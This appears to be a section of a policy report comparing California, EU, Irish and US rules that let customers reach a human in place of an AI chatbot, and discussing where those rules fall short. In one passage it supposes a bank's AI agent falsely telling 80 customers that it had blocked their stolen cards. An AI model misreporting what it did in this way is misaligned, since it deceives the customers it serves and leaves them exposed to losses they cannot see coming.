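The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded in *Customer service chatbots* (2026) that the good-faith standard, added in April, significantly reduced the burden on companies. The Assembly's judiciary committee worried that "good faith" was too vague. A later definition clarified the term, mainly in the companies' favour.

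Reason Foundation proposed judging companies instead by whether customers get their problems solved. This is better in principle, because reaching someone quickly does little good if that person cannot help. But it would require an agreed test of resolution, and several vendors count a problem as resolved when the customer goes silent. A time limit is cruder but much easier to check, as long as the company logs each request and its outcome. California could have required both a log and regular checks on a sample of results.

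### Rules in Europe and in Washington

The EU right to talk to a human instead of an AI chatbot comes from Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which covers financial services that people buy at a distance, such as online or by phone. The Irish rules let consumers ask for a person when they buy financial products this way, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran (2026). *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026), a July 2026 report for the Irish radio station Newstalk, described the right more broadly, saying that shoppers would soon have it.

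EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026. Ireland signed its regulations on 30 June, according to Matheson's *Ireland’s new distance financial services rules*. The regulations cover financial services sold at a distance, so they don't help an Irish shopper with a missing parcel.

The purpose also differs from California's. The European Parliament summarises the right as a way for consumers to understand how a contract would affect their finances. The right applies before the customer signs and, according to Lexgo, afterwards if justified. A person who explains a loan before the customer commits can prevent a costly misunderstanding, whereas much customer service deals with problems after the purchase.

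Two US senators proposed the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025. The bill would require whoever answers a customer to disclose their location and whether they are an AI. The customer could then ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States. In June 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee said federal efforts in this area had so far been unsuccessful.

California already guaranteed access to a person in one industry. Food delivery platforms must give customers a way to contact a person and, if they use an automated system, must "promptly" connect customers who have a concern to a person.

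| Rule | What triggers the duty | Time limit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, large companies | A request for a person | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Public prosecutors, with fines |
| California, food delivery | A customer with a concern | "Promptly" | State law |
| EU, financial services at a distance | A request, where the seller uses tools such as chatbots | None in minutes | Each country's national law |
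| US Senate bill, 2025 | The contact itself for disclosure, a request for transfer | Immediate disclosure | None, as it is not law |
| Missouri food-aid order, 2025 | A call to the line | 20 minutes for 90% of callers | A federal court, until an appeals court vacated the order |

Of these rules, only the Missouri order sets a target for a share of all callers. Such a target can reveal a general shortage of staff, but an operator can meet it while neglecting the remaining tenth of callers. California's rule gives the same right to every customer who asks, but it produces no published figure showing whether a company generally complies. An operator's own log could provide the data to check compliance with both kinds of rule.

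### Customers who never ask

Air Canada's chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares. The time limit in a right like California's would not have started for him, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human would not have helped much either, because a customer can know that a machine wrote an answer without knowing that the answer is wrong.

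The size of the gap depends on how the AI agent fails. In the earlier example, a bank's AI agent failed to pass 80 fraud reports to staff, and customers lost $40,000. If the agent had obviously got stuck in 60 of those cases, and those customers had asked for a person and had their cards blocked in time, the loss would have been $10,000. If it had instead falsely told all 80 customers that it had blocked their cards, nobody would have asked for a person, and the loss would still have been $40,000. The right to a human therefore helps most when the AI agent fails obviously, as phone menus do.

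Other customers want a person but cannot get the system to recognise the request. CalChamber pointed out that some callers do not know how to frame their question. The right should help them, because asking for a person is much easier than explaining a muddled problem. It helps less if speech recognition fails on the request itself, or if the system blocks the customer's language, as NatWest's did with messages that were not in English. It also does not help callers who cannot get past the opening menu, like Andrew Dallas in Missouri. The law gives no guidance on any of these cases.

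The final text may allow companies to hide the option to reach a person. In June the bill required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to ask for a person, but the final version requires only a "simple" way. A company could argue that its phone line complies if pressing 0 works, even if the menu never mentions it. Few callers who need that option are likely to find it. But a company that doesn't act on a plain request until the customer repeats it is taking a legal risk, because the time limit probably starts with the first request.

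The right also applies only during a company's regular business hours, which the text describes as ten hours a day over five days or eight hours a day over seven. That is 50 or 56 hours, about a third of the week. CalChamber had complained that the earlier requirement of 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. left the time zone unclear, and the final text uses the hours when the company normally provides customer service. A company in New York that closes at 6 p.m. would stop answering at 3 p.m. in California, before many people there finish work. Someone who discovers a theft on Friday evening might have to wait until Monday.

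The right to reach a human mainly reduces two of the harms that containment figures hide, which are failing to reach anyone and giving up during a long wait. It can also prevent a missed deadline if the customer knows that the machine has not dealt with her request. If the machine gives her a wrong answer or takes a wrong action on her account, the right helps only after she discovers the mistake, by getting it fixed faster. California's law does not cover public bodies, where the worst waits on record in this field occurred, at Missouri's food-aid line, the IRS and HMRC.

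Protecting the other customers requires rules that apply even when they don't ask for a person. The tribunal in Moffatt's case made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake, which gives companies a reason to check answers before customers act on them. A law could also start its time limit when a customer reports a stolen card, whether or not she asks for a person, and require each company to keep its stolen-card line open all night.
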